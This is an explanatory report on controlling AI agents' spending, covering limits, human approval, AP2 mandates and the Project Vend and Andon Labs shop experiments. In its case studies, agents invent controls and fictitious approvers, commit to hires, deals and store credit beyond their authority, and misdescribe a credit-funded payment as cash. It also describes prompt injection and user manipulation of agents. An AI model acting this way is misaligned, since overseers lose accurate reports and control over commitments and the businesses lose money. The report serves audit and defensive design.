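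A company can base the shared limit on normal spending. If twenty agents usually spend $4,000 each a month, they spend $80,000 in total, and a limit of $120,000 leaves an extra $40,000 for busy months. The individual limits should fall too. If each agent can spend $50,000, three faulty agents could use up the shared allowance and leave the other seventeen unable to buy anything. With individual limits of $10,000, those three could spend at most $30,000.

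The multiplication problem recurs when agents hand work to other agents. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for AI agents, deals with it by splitting budgets. If an agent with $5,000 gives $1,000 to a helper, the agent has $4,000 left, so the total cannot grow. An early version accepted negative amounts, which could increase the first agent's allowance. The next version fixed this, but the bug shows that the code enforcing a limit also needs testing. *Agent libOS* (2026) counts each charge against the agent that incurs it and every agent above it in the chain.

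A shared limit also has to count costs early enough to block the call that would exceed it. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, tested a gateway that recorded the cost of a model call only after the call had finished. It could refuse the next call but not the one that broke the budget, and with twenty agents working at once, twenty calls might already be under way. *Agent libOS* instead reserves the maximum cost before a call starts and later adjusts it to the actual use, much as a card issuer holds money before the merchant collects it.

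### What an audit could still find

An auditor who confirmed that every limit worked could still find a lot wrong with an agent's spending.

Auditors often find a series of small payments that together exceed the amount that requires approval. For example, a company might require a manager's approval above $1,000, but its records show twelve payments of $800 to one supplier in a week, or $9,600 in all. This may be innocent, for example if the supplier bills for each item separately. The auditor would group payments by supplier and date, and recommend a weekly limit for each supplier.

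A single purchase may also be split across several agents or payment methods. Each card and wallet has its own total, so none shows the whole amount. Card rules, such as Lithic's limits on card authorisations, do not cover bank transfers, which do not pass through the card network. If an agent has a card limited to $5,000 a day and can also submit invoices for payment by bank transfer, its total daily spending can exceed $5,000. The company needs a list of every way each agent can pay and a total that covers them all.

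A card limit may also come too late to prevent a debt. If a cloud provider charges after use, a declined card leaves the company owing the money. *Virtual cards for AI agents*, a guide from the card company Ramp, lists buying extra cloud capacity as a leading use of agent cards and says that the controls prevent an accidental "six-figure cloud bill overnight". The controls limit only what the card will pay. To prevent the commitment, the company needs a control on the cloud account itself, such as a spend cap.

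Temporary increases tend to become permanent. Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT company SHI, says in IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* that people open up an agent's permissions to solve one problem and "then forget to go back and lock those permissions down". If a company raises a monthly limit from $5,000 to $20,000 for a December campaign and leaves it there for a year, the agent is authorized to spend $165,000 more than necessary over the other eleven months. Mauriello wants banks and other providers to build in permissions that expire automatically. Mavračić's format similarly requires every exception to a rule to have an approver, a reason and an end date.

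Spending within the limit but for the wrong purpose is the hardest problem to prevent. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of an agent with approval to renew a contract with a named supplier. If the agent accepts a cheaper offer from another seller, it exceeds its authority even though it stays within its limit. The company may have chosen the original supplier for good reasons, such as a security review or a discount on other products. A rule that names the supplier would catch this, but it would miss an agent that bought the wrong product from the right supplier.

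A $10,000 monthly limit on computing purchases would likewise slow the growth of an agent in a self-funding loop, but it would not control what the agent used the compute for.

### The case for looser limits

Tight limits stop work when an agent cannot buy what it needs. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, worked without them and found over dinner that a weekend coding session with an AI agent had cost him $1,000, according to Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner*. His account automatically bought more credit in steps of $1,000 without requiring approval, whereas many of his staff have limits and must ask for approval when they reach them. Jenkins found the bill annoying but was more worried about employees who felt they were falling behind.

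A tight spending limit can cost more than it saves. Suppose a company lowers an agent's monthly limit from $50,000 to $5,000, which reduces the largest possible monthly loss by $45,000. The lower limit also blocks ten useful purchases a month, and each delay costs $200 in lost work, or $2,000 in total. If there is a 1% chance each month that the agent will go wrong and spend everything it can, the lower limit saves an average of $450 a month, much less than it costs. It saves money overall only if that chance is above about 4.4%.

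A company rarely knows how likely a new agent is to cause a large loss, and a small company that could not survive a $50,000 loss should not set its limit based on averages alone. A tight limit is also less of a burden if it still covers routine purchases and a person can quickly approve exceptions.

The usual approach is to start with a low limit and raise it as the agent builds a track record. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that the economic value of agents comes from "expanding the set of actions that can be safely delegated". On this view, limits help make agents useful, because a company can delegate more when it knows how much it could lose.

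A longer record of error-free payments is stronger evidence that an agent is reliable. After 100 payments without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 300, it could be as high as about 1%. These figures hold only if future payments resemble past ones. A record of $20 software purchases is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a $20,000 contract, and an agent should probably go back to a lower limit when its underlying model is replaced with a new version.

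The record also has to be independent of the agent. Fireblocks suggests drawing it from payment records instead of the agent's own reports. Payment records show only that the payments went through, so a person still has to check a sample against what the company wanted to buy. A person should also decide on each increase in the limit. If the limit rose automatically with the agent's revenue, an agent in a self-funding loop could increase its own computing budget without anyone's approval.

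## Human approval of payments

A spending limit can block a $50,000 payment, but a $500 payment under the limit may still not make sense. A company needs an approval gate to catch these, where a person reviews a payment before the AI system makes it. People tend to check less carefully as requests pile up, which weakens the gate.

### What counts as approval

A company should count an approval only if it meets four conditions:

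- A named person gives it, and the company's delegation of authority allows that person to approve a payment of this kind and size.
- The person sees the payee, the amount and the purpose.
- The person has time to check the request and the power to refuse it.
- The approval covers this payment and no other.

Each person who approves payments needs their own login. If eight people share one called "finance", the company can't tell who approved a payment or whether that person had the authority to. The agent needs approval before it places an order, because once the company owes the money, the approver can't really refuse to pay the invoice. If the price of an approved order rises from $4,000 to $4,600, the agent needs a new approval.

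Silence does not count as approval, so Clemson University's practice of paying small invoices unless the buyer objects would not meet this definition. If a person does not answer an approval request before it expires, the system should refuse the payment.

The company also needs to know that the approval came from the person, not the agent. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the software that signs payments accepts a decision only if the person has signed it with a key held on their own device. The agent can request approval but can't grant it. The paper states that this works only if the agent has no other route to the signing software.

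### Four hard cases

Suppose a manager opens a queue of 60 payment requests and clicks "approve all". If she has read each request, the company has 60 valid approvals. But if she has seen only the $18,000 total, she has approved a sum without approving any particular payment. The system's log can help an auditor tell which happened. For example, if it shows that she opened the queue 90 seconds before clicking, she had an average of 1.5 seconds for each request. She also needs a way to refuse one request without delaying the other 59, or she will be tempted to approve it anyway.

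A standing approval, such as "the agent may renew any software subscription under $500", doesn't meet the definition because nobody has seen the payments it will cover. It can still be a sensible way to grant spending authority if it has a limit and an expiry date, but the company shouldn't report the renewals as approved by a person. Han (2026) argues in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* that a company should renew an agent's authority whenever there is a material change in the model, in how the agents work together, or in the evidence the company keeps. In his credit experiment, a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross a policy threshold. An update could also change which subscriptions an agent renews, even though the standing approval stayed the same.

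An approval based only on the agent's summary is hard to spot because the records look complete. For example, a manager might approve a payment that the agent describes as "Annual renewal with our usual analytics supplier, $900". If the agent has misread the invoice, or the invoice contains a prompt injection, the summary will probably be wrong. In Wang's design, the signing software reads the recipient and the amount from the payment itself instead of relying on the agent, and sends any payment it can't read to a person. Payment data rarely includes the purpose, so the approver also needs to see the original invoice or order.

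A reviewer who never refuses a payment may still be doing the job properly. Suppose 1% of requests are wrong, and a careful reviewer catches 70% of those and approves everything else. The reviewer would refuse about seven requests in 1,000. The chance of approving 400 requests in a row would be about 6%, and the chance of approving 1,000 in a row would be less than 0.1%. After 1,000 approvals in a row, an auditor should suspect that the reviewer isn't looking, that the reviewer has no real power to refuse, or that far fewer requests are wrong than the company thought. The company can check whether the reviewer catches errors by occasionally adding a fake request with an obvious error, set up so that the system can't pay it.

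### How AP2 records a purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to let merchants and payment companies check that a person authorised an agent's purchase. More than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, supported its launch in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The protocol relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. The signature lets others check which key signed the record and whether anyone has changed it since.

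AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate for the purchase and a Payment Mandate for the money. Each can be either open, recording the person's intent as a set of conditions, or closed, recording one particular purchase.

| | Checkout Mandate | Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Acceptable items, quantities and merchants | Conditions such as a maximum amount, permitted payees, a total budget or a range of dates |
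| Closed | The final basket, signed by the merchant | The exact amount, payee and payment method for that basket |
| Who checks it | The merchant | The provider of the payment credentials, the merchant's payment processor and, where relevant, the card network |

AP2's launch version had three mandates, called intent, cart and payment, and these names still appear in some guides. In the current version, an open mandate does roughly what the intent mandate did.

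When a person is present, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs it to fix the contents and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", such as a screen in a wallet or banking app. Ordinary software has to control this screen, because AP2 does not allow an AI model to do so.
3. The person reads the details, confirms their identity, for example with a fingerprint, and approves. The app then signs the closed mandates.
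4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token, a code the merchant can use to collect the money.
5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the current basket, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that basket.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

A person who won't be present for a purchase signs open mandates in advance, setting the conditions for it. The agent then chooses a basket and signs the closed mandates with its own key, which is identified in the open mandates. The merchant and the payment companies receive both versions and check the purchase against the person's conditions. In a sample from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the person allows the agent to buy one pair of gold sneakers from one merchant for up to $200 within an hour, and the agent buys them for $199.

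Under the definition above, only the version with a person present counts as approval of a payment. An open mandate is a standing approval, though it can be very narrow. The sneaker mandate, for example, leaves the agent almost nothing to decide. AP2 also allows open mandates that an agent can use repeatedly, such as every month for a year within a total budget. If such a mandate did not restrict the merchant or the items, the agent would make nearly all the decisions.

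A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the person's conditions can refuse to proceed until the person returns and confirms the purchase. This is a useful extra check, but a company shouldn't rely on it, since the merchant wants to make the sale.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature from the person's key proves that the key signed these exact details. If the trusted surface works properly, the signature is also good evidence that the person saw the details and agreed to them. The mandates and receipts help in a dispute because they record what each party saw. AP2 leaves the dispute process to others, so it doesn't determine who bears the loss from a bad purchase.

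AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign the mandates with its own key instead of the person's, after obtaining the person's consent. Merchants then have to trust the company that the person consented. AP2 also allows one company to take on several or all of the protocol's roles. If the same company built the agent, ran the approval screen, held the signing key and supplied the payment credentials, little segregation of duties would remain.

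A signature doesn't prove that the person read the screen carefully or had authority to spend their employer's money. AP2's standard mandates have no field for an employee's approval limit or the business purpose of a purchase. A company would have to add these fields, or check the limit and purpose in its own system before the request reached the signing screen.

A signature also does not prove that the purchase was what the person wanted. The agent drafts the mandates, and a prompt injection can influence what it puts in them or which product it chooses later. AP2's documentation says that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The conditions in an open mandate limit the damage. The consultancy Thoughtworks notes that researchers testing AP2 have manipulated the information an agent uses to decide what to buy. The company can then buy the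 wrong thing even if the wallet and the signature work as designed.

An auditor would also check whether an agent could use one open mandate twice. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting a mandate again unless the merchant or payment company has rejected the previous attempt, but it only says that payment companies "may" reject overlapping purchases. If none did, a faulty agent with permission to spend $200 could spend $400. The auditor would check the limit's units as well. AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, so the $200 limit appears as 20000, yet one of its examples shows a maximum of 100.50. A company that confused dollars with cents would set a limit 100 times too high or too low.

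### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a company's agents make 400 payment requests a day, and a person needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 20 hours, which would occupy two and a half people working eight-hour days without a break. One person working the same hours would have 72 seconds for each request.

The company could instead send only the riskiest 5% of requests to a person. Reviewing those 20 requests takes one hour, but nobody looks at the other 380 before the money is sent.

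Even full review lets some errors through. If 1% of the 400 daily requests are wrong, that makes four a day. Reviewers who catch 70% of them let 1.2 through on average, or 36 wrong payments in a 30-day month. A second, independent reviewer would cut the daily average to 0.36 but nearly double the hours spent on review.

The results of partial review depend on how well the company picks the 20 requests:

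| | Review all 400 | Review 20, good selection | Review 20 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | 20 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Requests nobody sees | 0 | 380 | 380 |
| Wrong requests in the reviewed group | 4 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Wrong requests caught | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.14 |
| Wrong payments made | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.86 |

The middle column assumes that the selection includes three of the four wrong requests. If so, the company gets 75% of the benefit of full review for 5% of the work. A real system will probably catch a different share, and a company won't know what share its own system catches unless it also checks some of the payments the system marked as safe.

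The amount of money reviewed matters as well as the number of errors. If the 20 selected requests average $4,000 each and the other 380 average $50, one hour of review covers about 81% of the money.

All these figures treat the 70% catch rate as fixed. The experimental evidence suggests that it would fall as the queue got longer.

### How people respond to approval requests

In its manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, asks the user for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

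Reviewers who approve almost every request may still be careful. If only 1% of the requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99%. To measure how well people review, Anthropic needed requests that the reviewers should have refused.

In one study, 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being studied but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the system replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

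Anthropic had an interest in human review looking weak, because it used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. Still, with more than 1,000 testers, chance alone can't explain a result this low, and the commands were supposed to be obvious.

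Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users may just have wanted a different approach, so not every rejection means they caught an error. But people seem to engage more with a decision about the whole job than with one about a single step. A manager might therefore review a purchase better if asked to approve it once, with the supplier, total cost and reason, before the agent starts placing orders.

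People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*). By around 750 sessions, the share was over 40% (Resilient Cyber, *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*). Over a similar span, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9% (Anthropic, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reprinted by The Greek Courier, 2026). Experienced users were apparently approving fewer actions in advance and interrupting more often when something looked wrong. Part of the change may only reflect people adjusting the default settings to suit themselves.

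Letting an AI system act and interrupting it when it makes a mistake works for code that a programmer can restore from an earlier version. It is much riskier for a bank transfer, because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts.

Many users also replaced individual approvals with standing ones. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. About 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. If a payment system offered a "don't ask again" button, a company could end human approval of its payments one supplier at a time without anyone deciding to do so.

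These studies measured software permissions, which are a different task from approving payments. A programmer gets permission requests in the middle of other work, while checking invoices may be an accounts clerk's main job. The clerk can also compare the payee and the amount with a purchase order. But a false invoice can look completely ordinary, unlike the commands in the experiment. Payment reviewers might therefore do much better or worse than 13.6%. The drop from 17% to 5% is probably the more useful warning, since long queues are tiring in any job.

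### Approving every payment or only the risky ones

Having a person approve every payment makes the most sense when there are few of them. At ten requests a day, full review takes half an hour and gives the company a named approver for each payment. It also doesn't depend on a risk score, which may be wrong about the payments that matter. A reviewer who sees every payment is more likely to notice a pattern, such as ten small purchases that together make the company dependent on one supplier.

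Some people review every action carefully. Anthropic says that switching to its automated check is "arguably a regression" for them, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

The opposing argument is that full review removes the reason for using an agent. Wang writes that "a human approving every API call defeats the purpose of delegation", and Thoughtworks says much the same about purchases. Both are right about agents that buy tiny amounts of data or computing, where three minutes of a person's time may cost more than the purchase. Reviewers who see only 20 unusual requests a day may also catch errors that they would miss among 400 mostly routine ones.

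The choice comes down to how much attention suffers in a long queue and how well the company can identify risky requests. Review by risk catches more wrong payments than full review if

share of wrong requests selected × catch rate for selected requests > catch rate under full review

If reviewers catch 70% of the wrong requests they see under either method, review by risk can't do better than full review. But if they catch only 20% when they review everything and 70% when they review a short list, review by risk does better as long as the list includes more than about 29% of the wrong requests, which isn't a demanding standard. For a company with hundreds of requests a day, review by risk is probably the better choice.

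Wang's protocol shows one way the selection might work. It applies eight checks, including limits on the amount and the total budget, a list of approved recipients, and a rule that a person reviews the first payment to anyone new. Wang aims to block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions automatically while blocking or escalating at most 5% of legitimate ones, which would be about 20 on a day with 396 legitimate requests. These figures are hypotheses that Wang proposes to test, so they don't yet show how well the checks work.

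### Setting the approval threshold

The simplest way to select payments for review is by amount. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a three-minute check costs $3. If 1% of payments are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those, each check has a 0.7% chance of stopping a wrong payment. Checking is then worth the cost for payments above about $430, if the company would lose the whole amount of a wrong payment. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, the threshold would be about $2,200. A company with inattentive reviewers would do better to shorten the queue so that they check more carefully than to raise the threshold.

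An amount threshold on its own misses a lot. Thoughtworks suggests that the level of control should depend on how reversible, valuable and uncertain an action is. In practice, that could look like this:

| Request | Treatment |
|---|---|
| $40 of data from a regular supplier | Pay automatically within the agent's limits |
| $40 to a supplier the company has never paid | Ask a person, because the payee is new |
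| $300 a month under a three-year contract | Treat as a $10,800 commitment and ask a person |
| $400 by a transfer the company can't reverse | Ask a person despite the small amount |
| An increase in the agent's own limit | Ask a person and require a stronger identity check |

Wang's design includes this last rule and requires biometric confirmation, such as a fingerprint, for changes that widen an agent's spending power.

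A company that chooses which payments to review by risk should also check a random sample of the payments made without human approval. Checking ten a day takes half an hour and covers 200 payments in 20 working days. If thorough checks find no errors in those 200, the error rate among all unreviewed payments is probably below about 1.5%. Sampling finds errors only after payment, but it can show that the company's rules for selecting payments to review are missing some.

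The threshold should apply to each day's total with a supplier, so that small payments that add up are caught. If an agent in a self-funding loop bought $50 of compute from one supplier ten times a day, the ninth purchase would need a person's approval under a $430 threshold. That person would still need to find out what the compute was for.

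## AI systems that ran businesses and approved each other's spending

A company whose staff can't keep up with approval requests could have a second AI system approve them instead. The second system would work quickly and cheaply without tiring, but its approvals would be useful only if it caught the first system's mistakes. Anthropic tried this arrangement in 2025 with a small office shop run by AI agents.

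### A shopkeeper that could not pay

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, put a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The AI model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop under the nickname Claudius. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and used the messaging service Slack to deal with customers, who were Anthropic employees.

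Claudius never had a payment interface. In the first phase, it sent orders to a wholesaler, which was really Andon Labs. In the second phase, Anthropic again withheld payment tools so that Claudius had to check with a person before each purchase.

The shop lost money anyway. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, orders for metal cubes rose sharply, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a lot of cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Claudius also gave discount codes to customers who pressed for them, and gave some items away. When an employee pointed out that almost all customers qualified for the 25% staff discount, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days.

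Requiring approval for purchases does little to prevent losses like these. If a cube costs $80 and the agent has promised it to a customer for $60, the approver sees the supplier's price but not the resale price, so the purchase looks like any other. A discount involves no purchase to approve. Checkout software that blocked any price below cost would have stopped most of these sales. Unlike a purchasing department, the people running the experiment also had a reason to let bad decisions through, because they wanted to see what the agent would do.

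### An AI chief executive

For the second phase, described in Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), the company moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. It also gave Claudius better research tools, a record of what each item had cost, and a manager. The manager, an AI "chief executive" called Seymour Cash, set sales targets and told Claudius to get its approval for all financial decisions.

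The shop did much better, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. After the chief executive arrived, there were about 80% fewer discounts and half as many giveaways, but three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

The fall in discounts may have saved very little. A discount gives up part of the price, while a refund gives up all of it. In this example the changes match Anthropic's figures, but the starting numbers and the costs are invented:

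| | Number before | Number after | Cost of each | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | 100 | 20 | $3 | $300 | $60 |
| Giveaways | 20 | 10 | $12 | $240 | $120 |
| Refunds | 10 | 30 | $12 | $120 | $360 |
| Store credits | 10 | 20 | $12 | $120 | $240 |
| All | 140 | 80 | | $780 | $780 |

The shop makes 43% fewer concessions here and saves nothing. An auditor who looked only at discounts would have reported a success.

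An 89% approval rate doesn't prove that Seymour Cash reviewed the requests badly. Some customers probably deserved their refunds, and people who use Claude Code approve an even larger share of its permission requests. Anthropic's own assessment is better evidence. It thinks the shop may have started making money despite Seymour Cash, its chief executive, and gives more credit to procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and customers grew tired of asking for discounts, so it isn't possible to tell from the project how much difference any one change made.

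Seymour Cash also made at least one arithmetic mistake, a small one that a spreadsheet formula would have avoided. In a message that Anthropic published, it gave a revenue target of $15,000 and revenue so far of $2,649.20, and put the gap at $12,287.25. The correct figure is $12,350.80.

### Whether one AI system can sign off for another

Anthropic says Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses, which makes sense because both agents ran on the same model. As with two copies of one agent, a shared model weakens segregation of duties, even if the agents have different job titles and instructions.

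Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payment requests, 20 of them wrong, and a second agent that reviews them normally misses one error in ten. If the two agents' mistakes are unrelated, the second agent approves two wrong requests. If half of the first agent's mistakes come from a weakness both agents share, the second agent approves all ten of those and one of the other ten, for a total of 11.

A company can test for this before it relies on the second agent by giving both agents the same 200 invoices, each with a known error. If each agent misses 20 and their mistakes are unrelated, about two invoices should get past both (20 × 20 ÷ 200). If 15 get past both, the second agent is catching only five of the 20 errors the first missed.

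Using a model from another developer for the second agent would probably help, but perhaps not with the weakness that cost the shop the most money, which was going too far to please customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers agents that ran vending machines at several companies, using six models, including some from OpenAI. It describes all the agents as "very sycophantic" towards customers. Anthropic suspects that this comes from training models to be helpful, which most developers do.

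The approver also needs some independence from the agent it supervises. Claudius and Seymour Cash sometimes messaged each other all night, drifting from business into "eternal transcendence". Seymour Cash was also responsible for sales, which gave it a reason to keep customers happy. An approver that saw only the request, the invoice and the spending policy would be harder to persuade.

In Andon Labs' deployment with an AI chief executive, the agents below it never tried to overrule or sidestep its decisions over several months. The weak point was the chief executive's judgement.

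AI review can still be useful. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code caught many more dangerous commands than human testers did, though its task was much narrower than running a business. A company could similarly let a second agent refuse payments or refer them to a person, but never release them. Under this rule, Seymour Cash's 100 or so refusals would have stood. Its 800 or so approvals would have had no effect, and they wouldn't count as human approval anyway, because no named person with spending authority had seen the requests.

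### Invented controls and false approvers

Some of Andon Labs' agents described controls that didn't exist. One, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, claimed to use a tool that filled an online shopping cart and then stopped so that a person could place the order. It had no such tool, but kept insisting that it did when an Andon Labs employee challenged it. Another agent, running on a smaller OpenAI model, said that a pricing team reviewed every price change and that at least two members had to agree. It gave four names, all made up. Evidence that a control exists has to come from system records or from people, because an auditor who relied on that agent's description would have recorded good segregation of duties at a company that had none.

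Agents can also be wrong about who is in charge. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an Anthropic employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole group of colleagues had voted for one option. Claudius then announced that another employee had become the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to give the job back to Seymour Cash. At one of Andon Labs' sites, people copied a company employee's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent saw only users' names, so it couldn't distinguish the fake profile from the real one. No laptops were sold, because a person still had to approve the final purchase. The list of who may approve what therefore belongs in a system that the agents can't change and that identifies people by more than a name.

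Most of these incidents began with customers who were having fun. Andon Labs says that people tried to trick its agents several times a day at every site, and accepts that this makes the results somewhat less realistic. The sums were also small, with its seven machines making a little over $14,000 in total sales by August 2025. Ordinary customers would try fewer tricks, but a fraudster dealing with a larger company would have more to gain and might be more persistent.

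Anthropic later handed control of Claudius to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tested the set-ups from both phases. Anthropic wanted to see how the agent coped with hostile users outside the company's control, and acknowledges that the reporters found creative ways to get things free. They quickly talked the agent into giving away products and buying a PlayStation and a live fish, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore says the agent gave the PlayStation away too. The trial confirmed that the agent was easy to manipulate, but the free goods alone don't show whether an AI chief executive made any difference.

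### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). SFist (2026) reports that the only conditions were to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit.

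Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna said it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and deals to sell art on consignment (where the shop pays the artist only after a sale), without a person approving them first. An agent's account of its own controls is weak evidence, though this one fits what journalists have reported.

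With this much freedom, Luna bought too much of some things. One employee said it constantly ordered candles, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on the *New York Times*. It also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale in the shop. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has had the same trouble. Its agent bought 120 eggs, although the café has no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches (Willison, 2026).

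A spending limit would probably have missed all of these orders, because each was small compared with the budget. A rule about quantities, such as asking a person to approve any order that exceeds three months of normal use, would have worked better. For a shop with no sales history, somebody would have to estimate normal use first.

The shop had lost about $13,000 by late April, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, relaying a Bloomberg report. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. If that means sales, it looks too low. Rent of $7,500 a month is about $250 a day, and one employee at $23 an hour costs $184 for an eight-hour day, which leaves $66 for stock and everything else. If goods cost half their selling price, the shop would need sales of nearly $870 a day to cover rent and one employee.

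Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In mid-August, four months after it opened, the shop had made sales but no profit, Stan reports. A company that based Luna's budget on its forecasts would have given it too much money.

The shop also tested using an AI system, Luna, to approve human spending. An employee asked to buy snacks with the company card, and Luna agreed but then withdrew its approval. The employee bought them anyway, according to Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*. Luna's reversal didn't stop the purchase because the card still worked.

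The same employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation before carrying it out. The company is the legal employer of everyone at the shop, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI system's judgement alone. An agent could lose track of a spending policy that exists only in its memory, as Luna did with the attendance policy.

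One shop and one café can't show how agents in general handle a budget, and the mistakes agents make may change as models do. Barmann reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has said developers increasingly train models to be "more ruthless and follow goals". A company's rules for restraining an overly generous agent might do little to stop a later model from making harsh or risky deals to increase profit.

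### Promises that cost nothing on the day

Card limits and payment approvals apply only when money moves, which is too late to prevent a commitment such as an order, a lease or a job offer. Whether an agent's promise legally binds the company is a separate question.

Claudius came close to making two such commitments in Project Vend's second phase. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, it asked that employee to become its security officer and began negotiating pay, offering $10 an hour. This was well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. When another employee pointed this out, Claudius backed down and said that the chief executive, another agent running on the same model, would have had to approve the job anyway.

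In the other case, an engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash responded enthusiastically and proposed $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds. If the market price was higher in January, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it was lower, the customer would pay the shop. Neither agent flagged a problem. Another employee then told them about the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958 that bans such contracts, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan.

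At one of Andon Labs' machines, an agent offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for 1,000 of these credits, and the agent agreed to sell him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 with that credit.

| Promise | Paid out that day | Possible later cost |
|---|---|---|
| Security officer at $10 an hour | $0 | $10,400 a year for 20 hours a week |
| Onion contract | $0 | $140 if onions reach $1 a pound, and more if they rise further |
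| Store credit | $0 | Goods priced at up to $50,000 |

None of the three would have triggered a spending limit. The onion contract had no maximum cost, so even a person reviewing it would have had to work out how much the shop could lose.

At Andon Market, people made the largest commitment, a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The rent totals $270,000, nearly three times Luna's whole budget. But Luna arranged the shop's internet service, waste collection and security system, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, which quotes NBC News. Luna also told Sherwood News that it might rent out space at the back to another business, which would bring in money but also make Andon Labs a landlord.

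bzh.life reports that Luna also applied for credit. A prefunded balance protects a company less if its agent can borrow, because a $20,000 loan paid into a $10,000 account would triple what the agent could spend. A company that relies on prefunding should therefore forbid its agents to borrow.

Hiring is another commitment that agents have started to handle. The lead agent at the Stockholm café advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates and made job offers without human involvement, according to Fortune (2026). A company could let an agent do everything before the offer and have a person send the offer.

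### Ten small purchases

A series of purchases can also commit a company to something nobody approved, even if the agent had authority to make each one. The agent that sold the $50,000 of credit was running a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders such as a Tesla Cybertruck. The orders brought in $40, and the agent estimated that fulfilling them would have cost about $493,345. It eventually asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled them. In its message, the agent described the customer's $1,000 as a major cash injection, although it had let him pay with store credit.

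Ordinary purchases add up more quietly. Suppose an agent runs a gift shop and may make any payment of up to $1,000. In its first month it signs ten contracts, with invented prices:

| Contract | Monthly cost | Months | Total owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | $100 | 24 | $2,400 |
| Waste collection | $150 | 36 | $5,400 |
| Alarm service | $60 | 36 | $2,160 |
| Checkout software | $90 | 12 | $1,080 |
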